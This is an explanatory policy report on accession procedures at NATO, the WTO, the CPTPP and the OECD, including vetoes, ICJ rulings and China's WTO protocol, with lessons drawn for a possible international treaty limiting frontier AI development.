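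Sweden and Finland applied together to join NATO on 18 May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Turkey objected, mainly because it accused them of sheltering members of Kurdish groups that it considers terrorist. On 28 June the three governments signed a memorandum in which Turkey agreed to support the invitation and the two applicants agreed to address its complaints. By the end of September, 28 of the 30 allies had ratified both protocols, leaving only Turkey and Hungary. Finland joined the following April, after both had ratified its protocol, but Sweden didn't become a member until 7 March 2024, almost 22 months after it applied.

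While waiting for admission, Sweden amended its constitution and passed a law against taking part in terrorist organisations. Turkey's parliament ratified in January 2024, and within days the American government approved the sale of F-16 fighter jets that Turkey had long wanted. Hungary's parliament ratified in February, three days after Sweden announced the sale of four fighter jets to Hungary.

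Turkey's complaint about terrorism was at least somewhat related to what allies owe one another, but the aircraft had nothing to do with Sweden's fitness to be a member. Still, the veto worked well for the two governments that waited, so others are likely to use it in the same way.

This delay mainly harmed Sweden, because NATO's guarantee of collective defence didn't yet cover it. In an agreement that limited AI development, a delay would also harm the members, because an applicant waiting to join would have no obligation to observe the limits. Provisional application could partly solve this problem if the treaty let an applicant accept the limits while it waited.

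### Two rulings on refusing a state

An existing member can still veto a state that meets every published condition. The International Court of Justice has twice considered whether a member may do this, and found against the member both times.

The first case arose from a deadlock at the United Nations. A state applying to join the UN needs a recommendation from the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto, and then a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. In 1947 the Soviet Union said it would support Italy and Finland only if the UN also admitted Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The General Assembly asked the Court whether a member could attach such a condition to its vote.

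Article 4 of the UN Charter opens membership to peace-loving states that accept the Charter's obligations and, in the organisation's judgment, are able and willing to carry them out. In its advisory opinion of May 1948, the Court held by nine votes to six that this list of conditions is complete. A member that recognises that an applicant meets them can't demand something further, such as the admission of other states. The Court reasoned that the Charter's conditions would lose their significance if members could add their own.

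The opinion let members consider any fact that they could reasonably and in good faith connect with the listed conditions, and a government can connect many things with "peace-loving". The Court also declined to examine a government's unspoken reasons for its vote. The rule therefore restrains a government only if it openly demands a trade, as the Soviet Union had.

The Court's advice made little difference in practice. The deadlock lasted until December 1955, when UN members ended it with the kind of package deal the Court had advised against, admitting 16 states at once, including the five from the original dispute.

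The second case arose from the Interim Accord, which Greece and its northern neighbour signed in 1995 to manage their dispute over the neighbour's use of the name Macedonia. Greece promised not to object if the country applied to an international organisation under the UN's provisional name for it, "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". At a summit in Bucharest in April 2008, the NATO allies said they would invite the country once it had settled the name dispute with Greece. The country took Greece to the Court that November.

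Greece argued that it hadn't vetoed anything, since NATO decides by consensus and the allies had taken the decision together. The Court looked instead at Greece's own conduct, and concluded from Greek diplomatic correspondence and public statements that Greece had objected before and during the summit. It saw no need to establish whether the objection had caused the outcome. In December 2011 it ruled by fifteen votes to one that Greece had broken its promise.

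The Court declined the applicant's request to order Greece to stop objecting. It considered a declaration of the breach sufficient and said it had no reason to expect Greece to repeat the conduct. The ruling did not bind the other allies, who weren't parties to the case and remained free to wait. The country entered NATO in March 2020, more than eight years after it won the case and only after it had agreed with Greece to change its name to North Macedonia.

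### Ways to limit a veto

Applicants are much more likely to get in if it takes more than one member to block them. In the simple model with 38 members, each with a 2% chance of objecting, an applicant's chance of entry is 46% if one objection is enough to block it, 82% if it takes two, and 96% if it takes three. A rule that required three objections to block an applicant would have let Sweden in by the end of September 2022, when only two allies had yet to ratify.

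A two-thirds rule makes admission much easier. With 38 members voting, an applicant would have a 97% chance of admission even if each member had a 20% chance of opposing it. But outvoted members may share less information or leave, and a government that expects to be outvoted may refuse to join without a veto. For a treaty on frontier AI, the governments with the most advanced models are the most likely to insist on a veto, and the treaty can't work without them.

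Drafters could keep a veto for those governments only and let the rest decide by majority. The UN Security Council works this way, but admissions can deadlock when the veto holders are rivals, as they did from 1946 to 1955. A majority rule can also fall out of use. WTO members may admit applicants by a two-thirds vote but in practice decide by consensus. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, requires unanimity.

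Listed criteria make it harder to refuse a state for an unrelated reason, because a member that objects has to connect its objection to something on the list. How much harder depends on the wording. Governments can argue for years over whether a state is "peace-loving" or shares their values, but they have less to argue about if the condition is a deposited declaration or a law that the applicant must have passed. However, a state can meet precise criteria and still give members good reason to distrust it. To let members refuse such a state, drafters have to leave some room for judgment, which a member can also use as a pretext to refuse a state for an unrelated reason.

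A deadline works against delay. Waldock's rule of 1962, under which a member that said nothing for twelve months counted as consenting, would force a government to object openly or let the applicant in. This wouldn't have helped Sweden with Turkey, which was open about its objections. It might have helped with Hungary, whose government said that it supported Sweden while its parliament repeatedly put off the vote. Silence can't easily replace ratification, though, where a constitution requires parliament to approve a new ally. A deadline therefore works better when a treaty body makes the decision and no member has to ratify a separate protocol. (The five-year limit on Council of Europe invitations is a deadline too, but it puts pressure on the applicant and none on the members.)

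Promises not to object are the easiest remedy but, judging by the two NATO cases, a weak one. Greece broke its promise, and the only consequence was a declaration that it had done so. Turkey kept the promise in its memorandum with Sweden and Finland, but that promise covered only the invitation, and Turkey took another 19 months to ratify Sweden's protocol. To be useful, a promise would have to come from every member and cover every stage at which a member can block admission.

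A treaty's founders could get closer to that by writing the promise into the accession clause. Members would undertake to approve any applicant that met the listed criteria, and a technical body would decide whether it did. Governments would then argue over the body's findings and membership, but they would at least be arguing about the applicant.

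## Individually negotiated terms: the WTO

Each applicant to the WTO negotiates its own terms of membership, and an accession protocol records the result. Article XII of the WTO's founding agreement, concluded in Marrakesh in 1994, allows any state or separate customs territory to join "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO". The article doesn't describe those terms or set a deadline for agreeing on them, and the WTO has no list of criteria for new members.

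The phrase comes from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty whose rules the WTO took over. But a separate GATT article admitted former colonies of existing members without negotiations, and 64 countries used it (Davis and Wilf 2017, *Joining the Club*). The WTO has not offered this route since it began in 1995, so countries that joined later have had to negotiate their entry.

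### From application to membership

A government begins by sending a letter asking to join. According to the US trade office's *WTO Accessions*, the General Council, in which every member has a seat, then decides by consensus whether to set up a working party to negotiate with the applicant. Consensus in the WTO means no member present formally objects. Any member can join the working party. Some working parties have had only a handful of members, while Russia's had about 50.

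The applicant submits a memorandum describing its trade regime, including its tariffs, import licences, subsidies and state-owned companies. Members reply with written questions, and the applicant's answers usually prompt more. Uzbekistan, which applied in December 1994, answered more than 200 questions during 2025 and submitted over 30 documents, according to the Government of Uzbekistan's *Progress of Uzbekistan's accession to the World Trade Organization reviewed* (2026). After the working party's thirteenth meeting, in July 2026, members sent more than 150 further questions, the state news agency UZA reported in *Jahon savdo tashkilotiga a'zolik jarayoni bo'yicha muzokaralar davom etmoqda* (2026).

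Meanwhile, the applicant negotiates separately with each member that wants a deal on access to its market. These talks set ceilings on tariffs and determine which service industries, such as banking or telecoms, the applicant will open to foreign companies. In the United States, an inter-agency committee chaired by the US Trade Representative draws up a formal list of requests, according to the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy there. Ethiopia began its accession in 2003. By its eighth working party meeting, on 9 and 10 November 2026, it had opened talks with 17 members and signed agreements with 11 (WTO, 2026).

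When the bilateral deals are complete, the WTO's secretariat combines them into two schedules, one for goods and one for services, and the members that signed the deals check them. The working party also finishes a report on the applicant's laws and policies. Most of the report describes these, but certain "commitment paragraphs" contain promises, which the accession protocol makes binding by listing the paragraph numbers. By October 2026, members had agreed on only nine of Uzbekistan's commitment paragraphs.

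The working party approves the report, the schedules and the draft protocol by consensus, and sends them to the General Council or the Ministerial Conference. Article XII requires approval by two-thirds of all WTO members, which would be 111 of the 166 members the WTO had after two accessions in August 2024. Members voted on Ecuador's terms in 1995, but later that year they adopted the present practice of deciding by consensus and voting only if consensus fails. After approval, the applicant completes its own ratification and becomes a member 30 days after accepting the protocol.

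Much of the work of accession is changing laws before entry. Ethiopia has reviewed more than 460 legal instruments, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Advances WTO Accession Negotiations At Eighth Working Party Meeting in Geneva* (2026). Uzbekistan brought 68 legal instruments into line with WTO rules in 2025 and has abolished mandatory certification for 747 categories of goods. The leverage members get from these entry conditions has become more valuable since December 2019, when the WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in disputes between members because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

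### How long it takes

Accession to the WTO is slow. In its annual accessions report, the WTO (2022) counted 36 completed accessions and 23 still in progress at the end of 2021. Those in progress had lasted almost 19 years on average, nearly twice as long as the completed ones. By then no state had joined for more than five years, and none did until Comoros and Timor-Leste in August 2024.

The average wait among states still negotiating would be high even if the procedure had not become slower, because these states include the most difficult cases and those that have lost interest. The average for completed accessions makes the typical wait look too short because it leaves out the states that never finished.

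Applicants also cause some of the delay. Equatorial Guinea applied in 2007 but did not submit its trade memorandum, the first document the members need, until December 2022, according to a WTO annual report. Uzbekistan's process stalled for 15 years before resuming in 2020. Timor-Leste, by contrast, held its first working party meeting in October 2020 and became a member less than four years later.

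Governments also set targets that they can't meet alone. Uzbekistan's president announced in 2022 that the country would finish its negotiations in 2023, and later moved the target for membership to 2026. Uzbekistan was still not a member when the working party's chair visited Tashkent in November 2026, and the WTO (2026) listed outstanding laws and agricultural subsidies as the main obstacles. Ethiopia had also committed to finishing by 2026, according to ENA's *WTO Director-General Praises Ethiopia's Progress in Accession Talks*. It has held half of its eight working party meetings since the start of 2025, but six bilateral agreements were still unsigned in November and its next meeting had no date.

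### Where the bargaining power lies

In an ordinary trade negotiation, each government offers to open its market in return for concessions from the others, but in an accession only the applicant makes offers. In return, it benefits from the commitments members have already made to one another. Members don't lower their tariffs any further for the newcomer.

The WTO's rule of equal treatment strengthens the members' position further. The Farm Foundation (2019), an American agricultural policy group, points out that any concession an applicant makes in a bilateral deal must apply equally to every member. Suppose an applicant charges 20% on imported machinery, and Japan negotiates a ceiling of 12%. If the European Union later obtains 8%, the applicant's schedule will set the ceiling at 8%, and Japan will benefit too. For each product, the applicant must therefore accept the most demanding terms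 that any member negotiated.

This makes it attractive to settle late, because a member that waits receives the concessions others have won and keeps its leverage to ask for more. Uzbekistan's recent progress fits this pattern. It completed talks with 11 members in 2025, bringing the total to 33, where it remained in early October 2026. By 24 October the total was "more than 34", according to UZA's *JST O'zbekistonda bozor iqtisodiyotiga o'tish bilan bog'liq islohotlarni e'tirof etmoqda* (2026). The slowdown could also have a cause other than strategic delay, such as the small number of members left to negotiate with.

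A member can block an applicant before negotiations begin. Iran applied in 1996, and the United States refused to let the General Council set up a working party until 2005. Officially, it was still reviewing Iran's trade policies. The United States changed its position when it and the Europeans wanted to offer Iran an incentive in talks about its nuclear programme. Iran then took four years to submit its memorandum, and from 2011 to 2015 the working party did little because members wouldn't agree on a chair.

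Small members can do the same near the end. Georgia, whose economy was less than a hundredth the size of Russia's, held up Russia's accession over trade through Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions that Russia had recognised as independent after the 2008 war. Georgia's demand concerned customs, but to meet it Russia had to settle part of a territorial conflict. In November 2011, Swiss mediators secured an agreement that a private company would monitor goods passing through the regions, and the members approved Russia's terms the following month.

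Smaller agreements within the WTO have this problem too. The Government Procurement Agreement, which opens public contracts to foreign bidders and binds only the members that join it, has its own accession process. Costa Rica expected to join in 2025, but one party's unresolved concerns delayed its accession, according to *WTO procurement agreement modest developments in 2025*.

The two-thirds rule legally allows members to overrule a hold-out at the final vote. They don't use it, probably because each government knows it might be in the minority next time. A final vote also can't help an applicant that still needs consensus approval for its working party or the working party's report.

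Members can bargain this hard because an applicant usually needs the WTO more than they need the applicant. An agreement limiting frontier AI would be different, because its members would badly want restraint from a state with large numbers of advanced chips. That state could use this to demand easier terms than other applicants.

### Who gets harsher terms

Several researchers have tried to measure what determines how much a country must concede to join. In *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?*, Pelc (2011) compared the commitments of 18 recent entrants on individual products with the tariffs each country had charged before joining. He used a customs classification that distinguishes thousands of goods and controlled for other differences between countries. He found that countries had to open their markets more when those markets were more valuable to existing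 exporters.

Pelc also found that middle-income countries received the strictest terms. Members demanded somewhat less of the poorest applicants, while the richest had skilled negotiators and obtained better deals. This suggests that accession terms do not depend only on how far a country's policies depart from the rules. Two countries with the same tariff on a product could face different demands because one had more customers for members' exports.

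The composition of working parties points to a similar motive. Neumayer (2013), in *Strategic delaying and concessions extraction in accession negotiations*, studied which members had joined working parties since 1968. He argued that governments join so that they can delay an applicant or extract concessions from it. He expected members to join if their trade with the applicant was large relative to their own income and the two had no trade agreement, or if their exporters competed with the applicant's. A member with competing exporters may want the delay itself, because it keeps a rival at a disadvantage, and in that case no concession will satisfy it.

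Davis and Wilf found a larger role for foreign policy. They collected the dates on which countries applied to and joined GATT or the WTO from 1948 to 2014. For 80 countries that had to negotiate, 62 of which joined in that period, they used a statistical model to estimate which characteristics were associated with a higher chance of joining in any given year. Each additional point on a scale from -100 to 100 measuring how closely a country voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly was associated with a 1.1% higher chance of joining.

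On this scale, Bulgaria averaged about -44 in the early 1980s, and Bolivia about -6 over the four decades to 1987. Under the model, an applicant with Bolivia's score would have been roughly 50% more likely to finish in any given year than an otherwise similar one with Bulgaria's. More democratic applicants also finished faster, although the evidence for this was weaker. Neither a country's openness to trade nor its share of trade with members had a statistically significant effect.

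South Korea's accession shows how a friendly applicant could benefit from negotiated terms. It had high tariffs and export subsidies when it applied to join GATT in 1966, but it had been assured that it wouldn't have to liberalise much. The United States dropped its demands about the car industry, and South Korea joined the next year after three working party meetings.

Davis and Wilf acknowledge that their historical records can't establish cause with certainty. Most of the accessions they studied also took place under GATT, when members asked for less. Pelc's sample is a better guide to what WTO members demand today, but it covers only 18 countries. The two sets of results are compatible, because Pelc studied the size of the concessions and Davis and Wilf mainly studied the timing of accession. Davis and Wilf also tested concessions, and found that countries voting more like the United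 States tended to make smaller tariff cuts and fewer specific commitments. Members seem to demand larger concessions from commercially valuable applicants and smaller ones from political friends.

### What China accepted

China, which applied in 1986, has the longest list of special terms. Members suspended the talks after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, and China joined on 11 December 2001.

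Paragraph 1.2 of China's accession protocol makes the protocol "an integral part" of the WTO Agreement. China's commitments therefore have the same legal force as the common rules, and any member can bring a dispute over them. Some of these commitments require more of China than the common rules require of other members, and trade lawyers call them "WTO-plus" obligations. Other provisions gave existing members additional rights against China.

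| Subject | Common rules | China's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on exports | Allowed | Banned, except on 84 listed products and up to stated ceilings |
| Trade-distorting farm support that members can ignore | Up to 5% of the value of production, or 10% for developing countries | Up to 8.5% |
| Emergency limits on surging imports | Generally apply to imports from every country | Members could single out Chinese goods for 12 years |
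| Reviews of trade policy | Every few years | An additional review each year for eight years, and a final one by the tenth |

The second row matters to Uzbekistan, which wants the threshold for developing countries. The WTO agreements already contain that threshold, but an applicant has to negotiate for it, as China did.

Paragraph 11.3 requires China to eliminate all taxes and charges on exports, except the duties listed in an annex and ordinary fees permitted by Article VIII of GATT. GATT prohibits most export quotas but allows export duties. Argentina, for example, joined GATT in 1967 and has long taxed its soybean exports.

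### The Raw Materials and Rare Earths disputes

In 2009 the United States, the European Union and Mexico challenged China's export duties and quotas on nine raw materials, including bauxite, coke and zinc. Restricting exports of a material can make it cheaper for factories at home and more expensive for their foreign competitors. China replied that some of its restrictions conserved scarce resources or reduced pollution. It relied on Article XX of GATT, whose general exceptions allow otherwise forbidden measures for purposes such as protecting health or conserving exhaustible natural resources.

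The Appellate Body ruled in January 2012 that China could not use Article XX to defend its export duties. It relied mainly on the wording of paragraph 11.3, which names two exceptions, the annex and Article VIII, but doesn't mention Article XX. Paragraph 5.1 of the same protocol, on the right to import and export, preserves China's right to regulate trade consistently with the WTO Agreement. In 2009, in a dispute over books and films, the Appellate Body had held that this phrase let China invoke Article XX. It therefore treated the absence of similar words in paragraph 11.3 as deliberate.

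China could still invoke Article XX for its quotas, because the ban on quotas is in GATT. Oddly, this meant China could defend quotas on conservation grounds, though the common rules generally prohibit them, but could not defend duties that way, though the common rules allow them.

The same question arose again in 2012, when the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's export restrictions on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. Rare earths are metals used in magnets and electronics, and China then mined almost all of the world's supply. Two of the three panellists followed the earlier ruling. The third dissented, arguing that China kept the general exceptions unless it had explicitly given them up.

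On appeal, China argued that paragraph 1.2 attached each promise in the protocol to whichever WTO agreement covered the same subject. A promise about export duties would then be attached to GATT and subject to its exceptions. The Appellate Body rejected this argument in August 2014. It found that paragraph 1.2 made the protocol as a whole part of the WTO's rules, but that whether an exception applied to a particular promise depended on that promise's text and context. China lifted the quotas and duties in 2015.

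Both panels found that the duties would have failed the tests of Article XX even if the exception had been available, as the quotas did, so its absence did not decide either case. It could matter in future, because China would have no defence under Article XX even for an export duty that did protect health or the environment.

Russia's negotiators avoided the problem because its commitments on export duties, which members approved in December 2011, expressly allow Russia to depart from them where GATT permits. A few words account for the difference between the two countries' positions. An AI agreement with accession protocols would need to settle whether the main treaty's exceptions apply to each additional promise, particularly if the treaty contained an exception for national security.

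### Are tailored terms fair?

The argument for individual terms is that they let countries with very different economies join under one set of rules. Poland had a planned economy when it applied to GATT in 1959, so a promise to cut tariffs would have meant little because the state decided what to import. When Poland joined in 1967, it instead promised to increase its imports from members every year and accepted an annual review. Under a single standard, members would have had to keep Poland out or accept a tariff promise with little practical value.

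China's terms served a similar purpose. Its government controlled much of the economy, and members feared a surge of cheap goods. The right to single out Chinese imports for 12 years gave them some protection while they found out how serious the problem would be.

Demanding terms may also benefit the newcomer. Allee and Scalera (2012), in *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, argued that countries gain more from membership if they had to change more to get in. Some countries had joined within days and liberalised nothing, so there was little reason for their trade to grow. In a related argument, Ethiopia's trade minister described membership in November 2026 as a legally binding anchor that would protect reforms from reversal. However, Pelc found that members push hardest where a market is most valuable, so some of the larger gains may reflect the country's potential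 rather than the toughness of its terms.

Critics object that the system creates unequal members. India and Brazil were among the early members of GATT in 1948 and remained highly protectionist for decades, while later applicants had to open their markets first. Much of the difference depends on when a country joined and how much bargaining power it had. Small countries can find the process especially hard. Vanuatu's negotiators had agreed on terms by 2001, but its government put the accession on hold, and the country didn't join until 2012.

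Unequal terms can also last indefinitely. The special safeguard against Chinese goods expired in 2013, but paragraph 11.3 has no end date. China's protocol also has no procedure for revising it. China could ask for a waiver, but waivers are temporary and formally need support from three-quarters of the members.

The case for tailoring is therefore strongest when a term responds to a specific difference in the applicant's economy and ends on a set date. Poland's import promise met only the first condition, while the safeguard met both. China's export-duty ban is harder to defend on these grounds because it is permanent and other members may still use the same duties. Article XII doesn't require members to justify a demand, so an applicant that objects to one can only refuse and keep waiting.

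### The trans-Pacific pact

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) is a trade agreement that 11 countries around the Pacific, including Japan, Canada and Vietnam, signed in 2018. Like the WTO, it admits newcomers on terms agreed with its members, but it leaves less to negotiate. Members expect an applicant to accept the existing rules, and most of the bargaining is about access to the applicant's market. They also look at whether the applicant has kept its earlier trade commitments.

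Britain applied to join the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, in February 2021, signed its accession protocol in July 2023 and joined in December 2024. The protocol limited the delay that slow parliaments could cause. If some members had not ratified it within 15 months, it could still take effect between Britain and those that had, provided there were at least six. Canada and Mexico had not ratified when Britain joined, so the agreement did not yet apply between them and Britain. A similar clause would have shortened Sweden's wait to join NATO, although a collective defence guarantee is much harder to apply between only some of the allies.

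Members of the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade pact, must agree by consensus to open negotiations with an applicant. China and Taiwan applied within a week of each other in September 2021, and by the end of 2025 the members hadn't begun talks with either. Each is a large trading economy, but admitting one could antagonise the other, and some members doubted that China would follow the pact's rules on state-owned companies. Britain's accession was quick by WTO standards because the pact has fewer members and a fixed set of rules, but these features did not speed up the applications from China and Taiwan, which divided the members politically.

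## Review against members' standards: the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) relies on fixed rules even more than the CPTPP does. Its members, 38 mostly rich democracies, set common standards on subjects ranging from corporate tax to chemical testing. Before the OECD admits a country, specialist committees compare that country's laws and policies with these standards, and they can insist on reforms. Any existing member can still veto the candidate at the end.

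Indonesia began this process in 2024. The OECD (2024) published the terms in an accession roadmap, which describes each stage of the review.

### Opening the talks

The OECD's Council, where every member has a seat, decides whether to begin accession talks. It opened talks with Indonesia on 20 February 2024 after considering four criteria: like-mindedness, whether the country is a "significant player", mutual benefit and "global considerations". The OECD's *Framework for the Consideration of Prospective Members* traces these criteria to a 2004 report by a Japanese ambassador. Indonesia didn't have to meet the criteria in full at this stage, and the Council said only that it had made progress towards them.

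The Council adopted the roadmap on 29 March. It promised Indonesia a decision at the end of the process, but not a favourable one.

### From self-assessment to membership

Indonesia first had to write a self-assessment, called the Initial Memorandum, comparing its laws, policies and practices with every OECD legal instrument that applies to all members. There are more than 200 of these, and many are recommendations that aren't legally binding, such as the 2019 recommendation on AI. Where Indonesia fell short, it had to propose changes and a schedule for making them. It could ask for a reservation only if that was in line with members' own practice. Indonesia submitted its memorandum in June 2025, more than a year after it received the roadmap.

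The OECD's secretariat then divides the memorandum among 26 committees, whose subjects range from investment and tax to fisheries and shipbuilding. For each committee, the staff gather more information and write a background report. Two of the OECD's health experts, for example, wrote the report for Bulgaria's health review (Kendir and Jerez Pombo, 2026). Each committee discusses its report with the candidate, sometimes over several rounds, and can also meet without the candidate. Its chair may then send the candidate a list of problems and recommendations.

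Each committee must judge whether Indonesia is willing and able to carry out the OECD instruments in its field, and how Indonesia's policies compare with the best practice among members. For the comparison, an appendix to the roadmap gives each committee a list of "core principles". Some are quite definite. The working group on bribery, for example, checks whether Indonesia has made it a crime to bribe foreign officials and whether its tax law expressly stops companies from deducting bribes. Others leave a lot to judgment, such as the public governance committee's requirement of "a sound structure of government".

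The committees have power because each one decides which laws and other reforms Indonesia must adopt before the committee will finish its review, and adopts a formal opinion only when it is satisfied. In Bulgaria, another candidate, parliament passed amendments to the competition law in October 2025 that covered every legislative change the OECD had recommended, and the competition committee completed its review on 4 December, according to BTA's *OECD Completes Bulgaria's Competition Review in Accession Process*.

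While the reviews continue, Indonesia can attend the meetings of any committee that is open to all members. It can read the documents and speak, but it cannot take part in decisions or attend confidential sessions. It also pays for the process in advance, including OECD staff time.

When the reviews are complete, Indonesia will submit a Final Statement accepting the obligations of membership. These include all the substantive instruments in force on the day the Council decides to invite it, apart from any agreed reservations. The Council will receive the 26 opinions as one package and must decide unanimously. Under Article 16 of the OECD's founding convention, it may also agree unanimously to let a member abstain. If invited, Indonesia will sign an accession agreement, ratify it at home and become a member on the day it deposits its instrument of accession with the French government.

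### How this differs from bargaining

An OECD candidate can read most of the standards before it applies, whereas a WTO applicant learns the terms of membership by negotiating with each interested member. OECD members cannot use the review to obtain lower tariffs on their own exports, so a member gains less than it would at the WTO by withholding agreement until the others have settled.

Members do benefit commercially from some of the reforms. In 2026 Bulgaria was preparing to amend its foreign investment screening rules to give equal treatment to investors from OECD countries outside the EU, which would presumably benefit American and Japanese companies (Economic.bg, *Bulgaria is nearing the end of the technical phase of its accession*, 2026). But this change follows from OECD investment codes that also apply to existing members, whereas China's ban on export duties bound China but not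 most of the countries that had asked for it.

The committees are expert but not independent. Their delegates, who mostly come from members' ministries and regulators, take instructions from their governments. A government can therefore slow a candidate down by insisting in committee that a reform is inadequate. But it has to make that argument to people who know the subject, which is harder than withholding a signature.

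### What remains political

The roadmap makes like-mindedness "a fundamental requirement for membership". Indonesia has to show commitment to democracy, the rule of law, human rights and open markets, and the Council will review that commitment throughout the process. Members may also consider Indonesia's conduct in other international bodies. Indonesia joined the BRICS group, whose members include China and Russia, in January 2025, and a government looking for a reason to doubt its like-mindedness could easily cite this.

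The Council can also change the roadmap "in response to changing circumstances". Some flexibility is reasonable in a process that lasts years, but it means a candidate can spend heavily on reforms with no assurance that the requirements will stay the same.

Russia's candidacy shows that political events can end an accession regardless of the technical review. The OECD opened talks with Russia in 2007, suspended them in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea, and ended them after a Council meeting on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. The decision to end them had nothing to do with the policies under technical review, such as Russia's insurance rules and fisheries policy.

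Indonesia's own difficulty is that it has no diplomatic relations with Israel, an OECD member. In April 2024 Israeli media quoted a letter in which the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, assured Israel that Indonesia would have to establish relations with every member before the Council decided on its admission. Indonesia's foreign ministry replied that it had no plans to establish relations with Israel. According to the roadmap, bilateral issues "should not be an impediment" and the countries concerned should resolve them constructively, which each country could read as an instruction to the other. Israel would keep its veto even if Indonesia received 26 favourable opinions.

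### How long it takes

The dates below for completed accessions come from the OECD's *Accession to the Organisation*.

| Country | Talks opened | Became a member | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, Estonia, Israel, Slovenia | 2007 | 2010 | About 3 years |
| Latvia | May 2013 | July 2016 | 3 years 1 month |
| Colombia | May 2013 | April 2020 | 6 years 11 months |
| Lithuania | April 2015 | July 2018 | 3 years 3 months |
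| Costa Rica | April 2015 | May 2021 | 6 years 1 month |
| Romania, Bulgaria | January 2022 | Not yet | 4 years 10 months so far |

The eight completed accessions took about four years on average, compared with roughly ten for the WTO. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the OECD chooses its candidates and tends to pick countries already fairly close to its standards. The average also leaves out Russia, which spent almost 15 years as a candidate and never joined.

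Romania is close to completing its OECD accession review, which requires 25 favourable opinions. It obtained its 21st, on financial markets, on 26 February 2026 (Radu Dumitrescu, *Romania obtains 21st approval for OECD accession out of 25 necessary*, 2026). By 16 November it had 24, according to the prime minister, Luca Niculescu (Europa FM, *Premierul Luca Niculescu, despre aderarea României la OCDE*, 2026). The last few opinions have come slowly, with only three in almost nine months.

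Romanian politicians have counted the country's progress in different ways. In September President Nicușor Dan announced that Romania had met all 25 sets of technical conditions and was waiting for a political decision (Gheorghe, *România a bifat toate condițiile tehnice pentru OCDE*, 2026). The difference may arise because a country can do what a committee has asked and still be waiting for the formal opinion. In October, however, Niculescu said that a "small detail" remained for a government with full powers to settle (Income Magazine, *Niculescu, despre aderarea României la OCDE*, 2026).

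Catalin Dumitrescu (2026) wrote on 30 November, in *România ar putea deveni membră OCDE până la sfârșitul anului 2026*, that Romania could still become a member by the end of the year. An invitation by then seems more realistic, because even Latvia and Lithuania each took about two months to go from invitation to membership, and Colombia took almost two years.

Bulgaria started on the same day as Romania but is further behind. It had completed 13 of its 25 reviews by May 2025, according to BTA's *Timely Reforms Are Key to Bulgaria's OECD Entry in 2026* (2025), and 14 by that October. The foreign minister at the time hoped to finish the reviews by early 2026 and receive an invitation by the middle of the year. In May 2026 his successor said that 18 were complete and a 19th would soon follow, according to BTA's *Bulgaria Has Completed OECD Reviews in 18 of 25 Working Bodies* (2026). In September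 Cormann said that Bulgaria was at the end of the technical phase, but Vesti.bg (2026) reported that some reviews were still open.

The reforms still outstanding in May help explain the delay. Bulgaria had to improve the oversight of state-owned companies, introduce a deposit scheme for drinks packaging, guarantee the independence of its anti-corruption bodies and tighten the rules on campaign finance. Most of this needed new laws, some of which would restrict the politicians who had to vote for them. Bulgaria also spent part of the period under a caretaker government. OECD committees can only wait for the candidate to pass such laws, so much of the timetable depends on its parliament.

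### Do the reforms last?

Candidates reform before they join. Bulgaria reformed its competition law, and in Romania the process made dozens of state institutions change their laws or procedures, according to Mediafax's *Cel mai mare proiect coordonat de Luca Niculescu* (2026). It is less clear how much of this the OECD caused, because both countries belong to the EU, which requires some of the same changes, and a government that applies to the OECD may already want to reform.

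The incentive weakens once a country has joined. The OECD's founding convention has no article on expelling a member, so the Council can't threaten to reverse its decision to admit a country. Instead, committees can ask a new member to keep reporting on unfinished work, and the country agrees to this in its Final Statement, before it receives an invitation to join. Latvia's reporting ended in 2018, two years after it joined. Annual summaries still covered Colombia, Costa Rica and Lithuania in 2023, and Colombia also sent separate reports to the employment committee for three consecutive years. The reports show that some of the work was unfinished when these countries joined, but not whether they would have finished it faster as candidates.

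The EU also requires reforms before entry, but studies disagree about whether those reforms last. *Preventing Backsliding in Post-Communist Europe*, which used data on 27 post-communist countries from 1995 to 2012, found that the vast majority of those that joined the EU suffered substantial reversals in their control of corruption afterwards. *Why No Backsliding?*, which combined statistics with expert interviews and opinion data, found at most a slowdown in political reform. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things, since a country's control of corruption can worsen without its political institutions weakening.

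The more reassuring study's finding doesn't transfer easily to the OECD. The study attributes the lack of backsliding partly to the new members' greater dependence on EU aid and trade, which gave the EU leverage over them after they joined. The OECD has no common market and no comparable funds to withhold.

The OECD can still apply peer pressure after a country joins, and there is some evidence that this works. Edwards, in *Can economic surveillance make a difference?*, examined the OECD's economic advice to 24 randomly selected countries and concluded that it could lead to policy reform, although only pressure from other governments backed it. This suggests that reporting after entry is worth having, but it would be unwise to leave an essential reform until then, because the members can no longer refuse admission.

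### Tests for candidates, peer review for members

OECD candidates have to pass tests that some existing members would fail. Indonesia's environmental review covers its alignment with the Paris Agreement on climate change and the goal of net-zero emissions by 2050. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 but remains an OECD member. Indonesia must also show that it can investigate and prosecute foreign bribery. President Trump paused enforcement of the American law against foreign bribery for several months in 2025.

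Defenders of the system can reply that members undergo peer review, in which governments examine one another. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, a working group evaluates each party, makes recommendations and follows up on them. If a country still fails to act, the group can take additional measures (OECD, 2024). In 2008 the group publicly criticised Britain, which had dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia and still had an outdated bribery law. Britain passed a new one in 2010. In *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms*, Jongen (2021) studied the same group to examine how such reviews can contribute to compliance.

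Members are reviewed too, but this only partly answers the charge of unfairness, because a member that fails a review receives a critical report, while a candidate that fails one stays out. Indonesia's roadmap reduces the unfairness in places by using members' actual conduct as the standard. For example, Indonesia may restrict foreign investment in sectors where such restrictions are "not uncommon in OECD countries". Elsewhere it has to measure itself against "best" practice, and probably few members would do well by that standard in all 26 fields. A treaty could avoid most of this unfairness by testing applicants only on duties that members also have, and by regularly reviewing members on the same points.

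### What a technical treaty could borrow

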